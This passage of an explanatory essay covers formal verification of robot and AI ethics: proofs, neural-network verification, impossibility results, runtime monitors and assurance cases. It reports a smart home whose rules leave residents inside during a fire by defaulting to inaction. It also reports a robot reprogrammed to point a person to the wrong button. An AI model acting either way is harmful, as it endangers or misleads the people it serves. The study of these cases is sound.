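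A robot's ethical layer also needs connecting code to turn a scanner's output into the belief "worker ahead" and to turn the decision to brake into an electrical signal. If that code assumes that each scanner message arrives whole, it could crash on a split message, as the server did.

One of the two specification faults is disputed. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer ignored duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. The developers replied that their specification was never meant to cover duplicates. The technique is worth copying either way. Engineers could remove the warehouse robot's rule about loose loads and rerun the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require that rule.

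Other studies found faults in similar places. *CompCert* is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program does. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that none of CompCert's known bugs were in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which writes out the processor's instructions. This stage belongs to the trusted computing base, which is everything unproved that must be right for the guarantee to hold.

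*Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined a library of C code that Amazon had verified and found errors in the specifications. In one case, the proof had replaced some code with a simplified stand-in, and a mistake in the stand-in hid an error. Some bugs had survived for years, although a routine check had given signs of a problem. Amazon responded to one report with a large audit of related code.

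The risk is greater when engineers verify a design and then write the program separately. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* discusses Raft, a protocol with a formal specification that many teams have implemented by hand. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in finding fault with proofs, but it still estimates that these programs would have many orders of magnitude more bugs without the specification. It objects that the code is only as reliable as the programmers' assumptions. The proofs about the consequence engine have the same weakness.

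These results support Fetzer's critics more than Fetzer. Proof removed the faults it covered, and most of the remaining faults were ordinary mistakes that better tests could catch. Fonseca and colleagues' testing tools detected 13 of the 16 faults.

### Proofs about neural networks

The code that turns camera images into beliefs is harder to verify because it is usually a neural network. A neural network is a large formula with many numbers, called parameters, that training sets automatically. The formula is fixed after training, so engineers can still prove things about it.

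The main method works out the range of values that each part of the network can produce. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two such units. One receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. An engineer wants to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5:

1. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so the total is at most 2. This isn't good enough.
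2. The tool splits the problem at x = 0. If x is positive or zero, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is at most 1.
3. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is again at most 1. The property holds in both cases.

Each unit that could be on or off may require another split, so n such units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. This is state explosion again, and much of the research is about finding tighter ranges so that fewer splits are needed.

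*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best current evidence, which comes from an annual contest. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Competing teams vote on which sets of problems go into this track, so we can't assume that the tool would settle 94% of all useful questions about networks.

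The networks vary enormously in size, and so do the properties:

| Network's task | Parameters | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Five numbers describing the two aircraft |
| Classifying small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Each colour value, by 1/255 of its range |
| Recognising indoor objects from a robot's camera | 466,000–7.4 million | The camera's position or angle, for example by 0.01 mm |
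| Classifying large photographs | 138 million | Anything from one pixel to all of them |

Some of the problems set for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change, so its size is weaker evidence that large networks can be verified. Transformers, the design behind most recent AI models, are harder to verify. The two transformers in the contest had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Vision-language models for robots commonly have billions of parameters.

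The indoor camera problems are the closest to a robot's needs, but they still fall far short of them. A robot moving at one metre a second covers 0.01 millimetres in ten microseconds, but about 33 millimetres, more than 3,000 times as far, between two frames of a 30-frame-a-second camera.

Engineers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the contest classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and a tool could prove for 66% of the photographs that the answer would stay correct if every colour value shifted by up to 2/255. A network of the same design that had to tolerate shifts of 8/255 classified only 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%. Across six networks like these, the winning tool failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

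The tools also make mistakes. The winner had one incorrect result or missing counterexample, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an early prototype had 955. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, came second and doesn't appear in the list of errors. The researchers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they let the AI write the code, so the way it was made is no reason to trust its verdicts. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, which would be a better safeguard.

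### Why "this is a person" is hard to specify

To prove that a robot recognises people, somebody would first have to specify which images show a person, however fast the verifier is. For a camera, the specification would be a formula over millions of colour values that is true for images of a child in a raincoat or a worker seen from above, but false for an image of a coat on a hook. Nobody knows how to write such a formula, and if somebody did, the robot could use it instead of the neural network.

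The aircraft networks avoid this problem because their inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, which engineers can write directly into a rule. For images, researchers prove a substitute property called robustness. They take a photograph that a human has labelled and prove that small changes to it don't change the network's answer. This protects against some forms of noise and manipulation, but the proof doesn't cover other photographs. Robustness also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a network that labels every image "person" is perfectly robust.

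Another approach describes the scene instead of the pixels. One set of problems in the contest uses a second network to generate images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The tool then has to prove that the first network's estimate is close to that distance. This property is much nearer to what a driver cares about, and the problem has only five inputs (the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings). But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it leaves out a lorry lying on its side if the generator never learned to draw one.

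*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as an example of a property that is hard even to define for a learning system. It suggests specifications that accept some errors, such as requiring a detector to be right with a stated probability on data similar to its training data. Such a specification would give the first term in the sum of risks above, but it would also bring back the difficulty of testing, which proof was meant to avoid.

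### A robot that consults its own checker

*Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) shows that, under its assumptions, no single tool can determine for every robot's program whether the robot will always obey a given ethical or legal code. This limit holds even if the robot's sensors are perfect.

The first is for robots with unlimited memory, and relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. The argument goes as follows:

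1. Take a robot that always behaves ethically, and any computer program M.
2. Have the robot run another 100 steps of M in the background during each cycle of sensing, planning and acting.
3. If M ever finishes, the robot switches to behaviour that is sometimes unethical.

This robot always behaves ethically if and only if M never finishes. A tool that could determine whether any given robot always behaves ethically could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

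Real robots have limited memory, and van Leeuwen and Wiedermann accept that the assumption is too strong in practice. Their second result doesn't need it. Suppose one robot faces a dilemma in which going left is ethical and going right isn't, and another robot, A, sends it advice. A checker has to predict whether the advice will be ethical. The designers of A have given it a copy of the checker and the following instructions:

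1. Read the other robot's program.
2. Ask the checker whether a robot with that program would give ethical advice in this situation.
3. If the answer is yes, send "go right". If it is no, send "go left".

If the other robot runs the same program as A, the question in step 2 is about A's own advice. The checker is then wrong whichever answer it outputs, because A gives unethical advice if the answer is yes and ethical advice if it is no.

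This argument assumes that the checker is deterministic, always answers yes or no, and is small enough for a robot to run. It also assumes that robots can read each other's programs and current states. In dilemmas like this one, the advice must depend only on the robot that receives it and on that robot's situation. Otherwise, A's advice might depend on details of A that were left out of A's question to the checker. Finally, the ethical code must be "non-trivial", which means that in some such situation one possible message obeys it and another violates it.

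The result is correct, but it only rules out a single checker that works for all robots. It doesn't rule out a proof about a particular robot, such as the NAO robots' decision module, because that module chooses from a short list of tasks and never consults its own verifier. The argument also doesn't apply to a checker that may answer "don't know", and an inspector could reject any robot that gets this answer.

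Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that observers can't rely on an ethical governor in general. This seems too strong for a governor like Arkin's, which judges an action after it is proposed instead of predicting a decision from a program. There is no contradiction as long as the robot can't consult the governor beforehand and do the opposite.

They suggest avoiding the problem by limiting which programs robots may run or by avoiding non-trivial properties. The first suggestion is sensible, and is roughly what designers do when they write a small ethical layer. The second is less convincing. Their example is a rule that always puts passengers' survival first, but a robot could disobey that rule, so it appears to be non-trivial by their own definition.

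### Changing one line

All of these proofs concern a program as its designers wrote it. Vanderelst and Winfield showed how little somebody would have to change. In their experiment, the assistant knew which of the two buttons brought a reward and which brought a penalty. In its ethical form, it left the stand-in alone if it was heading for the right button, and waved and pointed if it was heading for the wrong one. The researchers then altered a single line in the part of the program that scores outcomes, and made two other versions:

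- The competitive robot went to the rewarded button itself, whatever the stand-in was doing.
- The aggressive robot pointed to the wrong button when the stand-in was heading for the right one, and otherwise did nothing. It gained nothing from this.

These were simple demonstrations, with three runs of each situation, but the point doesn't depend on the number of runs. To protect a person, a robot has to predict what would hurt them, and somebody who controls the robot's goals can use the same predictions to cause the harm. Verification wouldn't prevent this, because a theorem prover could verify the aggressive robot just as easily against a specification that required the person to lose.

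Vanderelst and Winfield suggest requiring a robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and to stop working if the check fails. They doubt that this would deter a determined hacker or an unscrupulous manufacturer, and conclude that preventing misuse requires laws as well as engineering. The check would also have to cover the code that scores outcomes, since that is what they changed themselves.

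Other computers commonly use a digital signature. The manufacturer signs the exact version that it verified, and the processor won't start any other. This protects against a thief or a careless technician and prevents the robot from running an unverified update by mistake. It doesn't protect against a manufacturer that signs a harmful program.

### Detecting a broken assumption

Since engineers can't prove the assumptions, the practical response is to watch for signs that one has failed. The motion monitor that checks people's speed already does this for one assumption, and another monitor could check that the comparisons in the NAO robots' module don't go round in circles. Similar checks are possible for each of the five assumptions, but all of them can miss something:

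| Assumption | What a monitor can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors report the truth | Whether the camera and the scanner agree | A person whom both fail to detect |
| The world model predicts well | Whether objects are where the model predicted | Oil that the robot hasn't reached yet |
| People behave as modelled | Whether anyone exceeds the assumed speed | Somebody who is about to run |
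| The checked model matches the code | Whether each decision follows the verified rules | A rule missing from both |
| Nobody has altered the code | Whether the signature is valid | A change by somebody who holds the signing key |

A monitor makes the robot safer only if it reacts in time. Suppose the robot's model predicts that a worker will keep walking straight at 1.6 m/s, but the worker turns 90 degrees. The gap between the predicted and actual positions grows by about 2.3 metres every second. If the monitor raises an alarm when the gap reaches 30 centimetres, the alarm comes 0.13 seconds after the turn, and a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 27 centimetres in that time. Engineers have to add those 27 centimetres to the safe distance. They could shorten the delay by setting the alarm at 10 centimetres, but small measurement errors would then stop the robot more often.

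*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes several working monitors. One team wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm meant to grasp space debris, such as touching the object in the right place and with the right force. The monitors detected the faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. The tests also showed that some requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. In another case study, a monitor checked the distance between a person and a robot hanging from an overhead track in a simulated warehouse.

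Engineers often specify the conditions in which a robot should work, called its operational design domain. For a warehouse robot, these might be a dry floor, good lighting and no children. A monitor can then switch the robot to a fallback when it leaves these conditions. One project in the same report designed a fallback for drones that inspect mines, where there is no GPS. If a drone loses its signal, it retraces its path and lands. A proposed robot for nuclear plants has a safety system physically separate from its main controls, so a fault in one is less likely to disable the other.

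The fallback needs its own proof, and that proof can't depend on the assumption that has just failed. The mine drone can't use its lost signal to find the way back, and a robot whose camera may be faulty can't rely on that camera to find an empty place to park. Stopping is often the simplest fallback for a wheeled robot, but a humanoid may fall if it stops, and a care robot may be holding somebody. If the care robot's camera fails while it is lifting a patient out of bed, it has to lower the patient using only the sensors that still work.

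## Whether the verified rules are the right ones

A robot with accurate sensors can run exactly the code its engineers verified and still do something terrible because its rules require it. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so it can't make up for a bad one. Designers with good intentions can write harmful rules without noticing, as happened with a smart home.

### A house that would not evacuate

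Dennis and Fisher describe a problem from their work on Juno, the smart-home system whose values change with the context. A smart home is less likely than a robot to injure someone, but a robot could use the same reasoning to rank its actions.

In this version, Juno followed the principle of double effect, which Catholic philosophers developed for actions with both good and bad results. A standard example is a doctor who gives a dying patient strong painkillers, knowing they may shorten the patient's life. The principle can permit this because the doctor intends to relieve the pain, and the earlier death isn't what relieves it. It would not permit killing the patient to end the pain.

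Juno's version gives actions and consequences a utility u, a number that is positive for good things and negative for bad ones. An action a is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself isn't bad: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. No intended consequence is bad: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence c.
3. At least one intended consequence is good: u(c) > 0 for some intended c.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: if x causes y and u(x) < 0, then u(y) isn't positive.
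5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

Here "x causes y" means that both happen and that y would not have happened without x.

The model assigns a utility of −1 to the lights being on, because they use electricity, and +10 to people being safe. It lists no other utilities, so everything else counts as zero. People can see when the lights are on or it is daylight. They leave the house if it attempts an evacuation and they can see. They are safe if they leave or if there is no danger.

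A fire then breaks out at night. The house has four options:

| Option | Result | Total utility | Conditions it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | People stay in danger | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Turn on the lights | People can see, but stay in danger | −1 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Attempt an evacuation | Nobody can see to leave | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Do both | Everybody gets out | 9 | 2, 3, 4 |

Only the last option saves anyone. But the people are safe because the lights were on, which let them see to leave. The lights being on, with a utility of −1, is therefore the means to people being safe, which is worth +10, and condition 4 forbids this. Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to this condition. In their printed listing, a simplified version of the model, conditions 2 and 3 also fail, because the listing includes the lights being on among the intended consequences and omits people being safe.

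Juno does nothing if no action is permissible, according to the 2021 paper by Dennis and colleagues that introduced it. The house therefore leaves everybody inside. Doing nothing also fails the conditions, but Juno doesn't check its default against them.

The team behind Juno couldn't agree on a remedy. One patch would be to ignore the cost of electricity during a fire. The 2021 paper already does this with the small cost of leaving the house, which it similarly sets to zero if there is a fire. But the designers would need more exceptions for gas leaks, burglars and falls on the stairs.

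Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. The −1 would then belong to "electricity used", which in the model doesn't help anybody to see, so condition 4 would no longer stand in the way. (To meet condition 3, the designers would also have to list people being safe as an intended consequence.)

This gives the right answer, but it depends on treating electricity use as an effect of the lamp shining, when physically the lamp shines because it uses electricity. An engineer who modelled the physical order would make the −1 part of the route to safety again, and the house would again refuse to act. Attaching the −1 to the electricity bill or the power station's emissions would be more accurate, since neither makes the lamp shine. Few people would guess that an evacuation could depend on this choice. *Landscape of Machine Implemented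 Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) raises a related concern about HERA, the ethical reasoner that Juno uses. A person has to build its causal model in advance, and the agent can't revise the model when circumstances change.

### Two kinds of property

The house applied the five conditions as written, so it had no bug in the usual sense. Dennis and Fisher therefore distinguish two kinds of property that engineers can try to prove.

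The first kind establishes that the program implements its ethical reasoning correctly, often by showing that it always chooses the least bad action according to its ethical theory. The proofs about the NAO robots' three laws were of this kind. A house that correctly applied double effect would pass even if it left people in a fire.

Some theories also don't single out a least bad action. One version of Juno follows Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should use a person merely as a means, and this principle can only rule actions out. On an evening when the children are quiet, it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights, without ranking them. Dennis and colleagues had to add a second reasoner, which compares total utilities, to choose among the actions that remained.

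The second kind of property establishes that the rules give the expected answer in chosen scenarios, as in the check that the unmanned aircraft lands on a road only if no empty field is available. For the smart home, the property was:

G(B fire → F D evacuate)

In 2021, Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. They proved this for the Kantian version and for a utilitarian version, which picks the action with the highest total, but didn't report a result for double effect.

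A property like this covers far more than a single test because it applies at any time of day, whatever else is happening. But it requires only an attempt to get people out, so a house that sounded the alarm in the dark would satisfy it even if nobody could see to leave. The required action can also be wrong. In a tall block of flats, staying behind a closed door may be safer than entering a stairwell full of smoke, but this formula requires the house to send people out regardless.

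*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) lists "sanity checking" properties, such as legal constraints and overriding safety concerns, separately from detailed scenarios. These properties seem especially useful for the effort they take, because someone who writes "people must be able to get out of a fire" doesn't have to foresee how the cost of electricity will interact with condition 4.

### Asking people to approve the rules

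Some advocates of explicit ethical rules think this second kind of check is unnecessary. In their view, the people affected can read and approve the values and priorities, and a system built from the approved rules is then correct by construction.

Dennis and Fisher present the smart home as a counterexample. Anyone can understand a rating that treats leaving the lights on as slightly bad, and most people would approve of it. To spot the danger, they would have had to combine that rating with the causal rules and condition 4, which even the researchers had failed to do.

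Experimental evidence also suggests that people are bad at checking specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check specifications for a game of capture the flag, written in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic with measurements and time limits. For each specification, participants decided whether it was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win), whether some plans that satisfied it could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time on average. Always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half the specifications were valid.

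Participants also tended to approve specifications they should have rejected. They were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed the team to lose. For a robot, approving a bad rule is more dangerous than rejecting a good one, which usually only causes a delay. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Translating the formulas into indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference.

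In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley and colleagues (2024) found 65% accuracy. Active-learning exercises didn't significantly improve accuracy, with or without feedback.

These experiments probably overstate the difficulty for rules such as "if the user is on the floor, call for help", which a nurse can judge from experience. But the specifications in the first experiment were only 17 to 49 symbols long, and a real robot may have dozens of interacting rules. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed that people could easily interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

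It would be better to ask people about the robot's behaviour. Engineers can use a model checker to find that the house does nothing in a fire at night, and people can object to that without knowing any logic. Charisi and colleagues similarly suggest that a care robot could explain what would happen in different situations while its user chooses the ethical settings. They also warn that many users may keep the default settings, in which case the manufacturer has chosen for them.

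Approval also depends on whom the designers ask. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed experts about the nine rules for their diabetes-care robot. One rule lets the robot share a patient's data unless the patient hasn't consented or the person asking isn't authorised. Two experts thought the exception protected the patient's autonomy, while another thought it reflected a legal requirement. The team adopted the legal interpretation.

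The robot does the same thing on either interpretation, but the difference could matter if the rule later conflicts with another one. A patient can often waive a rule that exists to protect their autonomy, but may not be able to waive a legal duty. De Sanctis and colleagues chose experts who were easy to reach (convenience sampling), and they acknowledge that the rules may miss ethically relevant situations.

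Dennis lists how to identify the stakeholders as an open question. The 2021 smart-home paper includes the questions of who is excluded when stakeholders are consulted, and when society's values should override those of the individuals consulted. A delivery robot's manufacturer can consult its customers, but most of the people the robot could hit are pedestrians who aren't customers.

### When people disagree about the answer

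People can also understand the rules and still disagree about them. In Philippa Foot's trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Dennis and Fisher point out that slight changes to such stories alter people's judgements, and that many of the stories have no generally accepted answer. Engineers can't write a scenario property for a story without an expected answer.

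The utilitarian and Kantian versions also disagree in everyday situations. In the smart home, a parent wants peace while the children are noisy. The utilitarian version turns on the games console whether the parent is watching television or wrapping Christmas presents. The Kantian version turns it on only if the parent is wrapping presents, because the children will benefit from them and so aren't merely a means to the parent's ends. Both versions passed the fire check, so that check doesn't help the family choose between them.

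Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson describe on their website *Machine Ethics* how they start from cases that people agree on, work out which duties matter in them, and derive a principle that balances those duties. This is sensible, but the robot will also apply the principle to cases outside the original ones, where its answer may be controversial.

Another proposal is an ethical Turing test. As Dyoub and Lisi describe it, a machine passes if a significant number of its answers to dilemmas match an ethicist's. This seems too weak for a dangerous robot, which could agree with the ethicist on 99 minor cases and then kill somebody in the hundredth. The same robot might also fail if its answers were compared with a different ethicist's.

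For safety, it may be more useful to prove that a robot follows a principle shared by most ethical theories. One example is that a robot should never choose an action if another available action would leave somebody safer and nobody in more danger. Checking for this would have caught the smart home's mistake, since turning on the lights and evacuating makes the residents safer and endangers no one. The principle doesn't settle the trolley problem, where each option is worse for somebody. It also doesn't cover values other than safety, so a robot that confiscated its owner's cigarettes could still satisfy it.

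When people disagree about what a robot should do, an institution may have to decide. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls disagreement about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable", but notes that many institutions use voting as an acceptable way to resolve disputes. A vote can give engineers a definite rule to verify, but the rule may still be unfair to a minority that bears most of the risk, such as cyclists in a city where most voters drive.

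Germany used an expert body, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose report contains ethical rules for automated traffic and a discussion of unresolved issues. According to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates spent ten months on the subject. One of them, Christoph Lütge, says a car facing an unavoidable collision shouldn't choose between people by age, sex or physical condition.

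One kind of equal treatment is easy to formalise. If two situations differ only in somebody's age, the car must make the same choice in both. Designers can guarantee this by never giving the ethical layer anyone's age. But if the layer chooses the action with the least predicted injury, accurate predictions would still tend to favour older people, because they tend to be more easily hurt. Ignoring frailty would remove that effect, but it would also stop a care robot from taking extra care around frail people. The designers still have to decide which kind of equal treatment the rule requires.

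*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas in Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act.

Some people think these dilemmas get too much attention. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* argues that, given what a car can know and how its tyres grip, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. If that is right, designers of ordinary cars can worry less about whom the car should hit. The argument doesn't apply to every robot. The warehouse robot carrying a tall stack of boxes drops them if it brakes hard, and a humanoid may fall over.

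Disagreements between cultures are harder to avoid, because manufacturers sell the same robot in many countries. Charisi and colleagues warn of "cultural imperialism", in which the ethics of the society that supplies the robots influences the ethics of the society that uses them. Even within one country, the right behaviour may depend on the setting. Charisi and colleagues cite a poll about whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, in which respondents' answers depended on who owned the robot.

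Drechsler and Plump allow for such differences by keeping the priorities in a table that each institution can edit. In one of their examples, a robot can prevent serious harm only by disclosing confidential information. Their table ranks serious harm at 90 and privacy at 40, so the robot discloses the information. If a hospital made privacy a hard rule, the same program would withhold the information and fail to prevent the harm, and engineers could verify that version as well as the original.

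### Ethical choices hidden in numbers

Many ethical choices look like technical settings. A robot's software has to turn continuous measurements into statements such as "this person is in danger", and Charisi and colleagues note that there are many ways to do this. For the NAO robots, for example, following an order mattered more than keeping the person further away once the person was beyond the 1.5-metre danger threshold. Someone who lowered the threshold to one metre would be giving obedience more weight, even if they thought they were only tuning the robot.

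Rules with probability thresholds raise the same issue. Suppose a care robot's first rule is never to endanger life, and its designers count an action as endangering life if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing somebody. If lifting a patient has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a fatal fall, the rule allows it. If 1,000 of these robots each lifted patients 20 times a day, they would make 7.3 million lifts a year and kill about 365 people, but a theorem that no robot ever broke the rule would still be true.

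The designers could limit the total risk per year instead, but they would have to choose a number for that too. A very strict limit might force the robots to leave patients in bed, which causes other harms. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) goes beyond the trolley problem to discuss choices of this sort, including trade-offs between capability and risk. It also discusses risk transfer, in which a design moves risk from one group to another. For example, a self-driving car that keeps further from oncoming lorries may protect its passengers but pass closer to cyclists.

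The values may also be numbers. In the 2021 smart home, being safe is worth five times as much as being able to see. A utilitarian reasoner adds these values up, so if the designers counted each person separately, five people being able to see could be worth as much as one person being safe. Nallur says programming such utilities makes a robot's sense of ethics "extremely fragile".

Numbers can also be wrong. The 2013 aircraft paper by Dennis and colleagues reverses the ranks in its brake-failure listing. It orders them correctly in the listing for the head-on intruder, which suggests the reversal was a slip. The paper's proofs covered only the intruder scenario, so they couldn't have revealed the reversal.

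The paper has a less obvious mismatch between its general policy and its concrete ranks. The general policy treats damage to the unmanned aircraft as worse than damage to property, but the ranks for the brake-failure scenario treat damaging the aircraft as less bad than damaging the runway lights. This doesn't affect the choice to turn left, since the other options endanger people or a manned aircraft. In another situation, though, an aircraft that follows the concrete ranks could violate the general policy, and a proof based on those ranks would still succeed.

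### Why it still helps to write the rules formally

People can agree on a rule written in prose while disagreeing about what it means. Charisi and colleagues report that Germany's transport ministry planned to stipulate that "property damage takes always precedence over personal injury". This presumably means that a car should damage property to avoid injuring someone, but it could also mean that preventing property damage comes first. A programmer has to give either preventing injury or preventing property damage the higher priority, and a reviewer can then see which was chosen.

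The smart home example supports formalisation for a similar reason. The researchers found the problem because they had to write down the utilities, causes and conditions precisely enough for a computer to apply them. A prose policy telling the house to follow the principle of double effect and avoid wasting electricity would have sounded responsible despite the problem. Formal checks on the home-care robot's rules also showed that its fire and consent rules could conflict.

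Drechsler and Plump accept that formalisation can't settle disagreements about values, but argue persuasively that it can show what each side's rules imply and where the rules give no answer. They say this makes ethical debate "testable, not unnecessary". Two hospitals that disagree about privacy could test their priorities on the same cases and discuss the ones where the robots act differently.

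Designers have to make moral choices even if they leave a robot's principles unwritten. Charisi and colleagues say that choosing a set of principles settles old philosophical disputes in an ad hoc way, and one objection is that engineers have no business doing this. But even a robot that learns its ethics from examples needs designers to decide which features of a situation it should consider. Charisi and colleagues point out that if designers include the consequences of an action and leave out the motive, they have largely chosen a moral theory already.

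A more serious worry is that people may trust a precise answer more than they should. The 2021 smart-home paper warns against treating such techniques as a complete solution, and notes that they could encode unethical behaviour as easily as ethical behaviour. That is a good reason to publish the rules along with the proof, so that people outside the company can look for scenarios where the rules give a terrible answer.

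Engineers may also need to repeat these checks once the robot is in use. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could store them as explicit rules, re-verify them against standard scenarios, and flag any preferences that seem to conflict with ordinary ethics. For instance, if a care robot learned that its owner hated being woken, it could check whether it would still wake them in a fire.

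## What the proofs are worth when deciding whether a robot may be used

Someone has to decide whether a robot with a verified ethical layer may start work among people. Depending on the robot, this may be a regulator, an employer, a hospital or an insurer. A theorem about the software isn't enough to settle this, because the decision depends on whether the whole machine is safe enough for a particular job in a particular place.

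### Where a proof fits in the argument

Engineers often set out their answer in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim about the warehouse robot might be that it is acceptably safe at up to two metres a second in aisles where only trained staff walk. The engineers divide this into smaller claims until they have evidence for each one:

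| Claim | Main evidence | What a proof adds |
|---|---|---|
| The robot brakes whenever it believes a worker is ahead | Model checking or theorem proving | Settles the claim for the version checked |
| Braking stops it before any contact | A motion proof, and brake tests on the real floor | Gives the figures to test against |
| The scanner detects workers in time | Trials and records from use | Almost nothing |
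| The rules suit this warehouse | Workers' objections and near-miss reports | Shows what the rules lead to |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A decision by somebody accountable | Nothing |

A proof can make some of the testing easier. If the motion theorem assumes that the brakes slow the robot by at least 2 m/s² and that the software reacts within 0.1 seconds, testers can measure both directly. They need to do so with the heaviest load and on the slipperiest floor that the instructions allow, but they don't have to stage thousands of near-collisions.

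Testing the scanner takes longer. By Ladkin and Littlewood's rule, testers would need 30,000 encounters without a miss to show that it misses fewer than one worker in 10,000. Ten robots that each met workers 100 times a day would collect these in a month. But somebody would have to compare the robots' logs with separate video, since the logs don't contain the workers the scanner missed. The figure would also stop applying if the warehouse started a night shift with the lights off. The assurance case would then need new evidence, even though the proof would be unchanged.

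Assurance cases can also be unreliable. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A theorem is harder to fudge, but it could encourage the same attitude, because someone who reads "formally verified" in the first row of the table may well read the third row less carefully.

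### Combining proof with simulated flights

Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, show what certification evidence for a robot's decisions could look like. In civil aviation, they write, manufacturers wanted settled rules before investing in autonomous aircraft, while regulators were reluctant to write rules for aircraft that nobody was yet flying in ordinary airspace. British guidelines at the time required an unmanned aircraft to be as safe as a manned one, to behave equivalently and to be transparent to other airspace users.

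The team wrote a BDI agent, called the Executive, to fly a simulated aircraft from one airport to another, and model-checked 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air, and 15 came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good sense people expect of pilots but no official document defines.

One seemingly trivial property requires the Executive to eventually delete any belief it has about its fuel level. The model checker found a violation in under six minutes. The Executive received fuel readings at three points in its mission but deleted them at only two, so it could hold both an old reading and a new one and approve a route for which it didn't have enough fuel. The simulated flights had never revealed this because the team always gave the aircraft plenty of fuel. After the team added the missing deletion, the full check took about two hours and found no errors.

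Simulation in turn led the researchers to correct the model behind the proof. They wanted to show that the aircraft always stays at least 500 feet from an intruder, which requires a model that includes positions and distances. In one scenario the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in the flight simulator. The aircraft changed direction instantly in the model, whereas in the simulator it turned at 0.83 degrees a second. With the slower turn, the model gave 929 feet. The researchers then repeated the check for about a thousand sensor ranges, and the 500-foot property held for all of them.

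The corrected model still overestimates the separation by 109 feet. This error makes no difference in this scenario, but an assessor would want to know the smallest separation across all thousand ranges, and whether it exceeds 500 feet by more than the known error. The simulator is also only a model, so flight tests would have to confirm its figures.

A more detailed model isn't always better evidence. If the modelled sensor reports only "intruder" or "no intruder", a model checker can try both at every step. If the model includes flight paths, some situations may never arise in it, so the checker doesn't check what the agent would do in them. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

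Even the 500-foot figure required judgement, because it comes from a rule about low flying. The rule about other aircraft says only that pilots must not fly so close as to create a danger of collision. Still, Webster and colleagues had an official rulebook to start from. A team seeking approval for the aircraft's ethical policy, which ranks people, animals and property, would have had no equivalent to show the regulator.

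### What the standards ask for

Robot standards mostly treat ethics and safety separately, and proof enters only on the safety side.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and the cells they work in. It sets requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits, including how reliable they must be, and now limits contact between robots and people. A manufacturer could use a proof as part of the evidence that the software behind one of these functions is correct, but the standard has no requirement about which of two people a robot should protect.

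ISO 13482, for personal care robots, comes a little closer. The 2014 edition lists wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard and requires designers to keep the risk acceptable, either by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the damage a wrong one can do. A proof about an ethical layer would help with the first. But the standard counts a decision as wrong when it creates a hazard, so it doesn't help a designer choose between two hazardous options.

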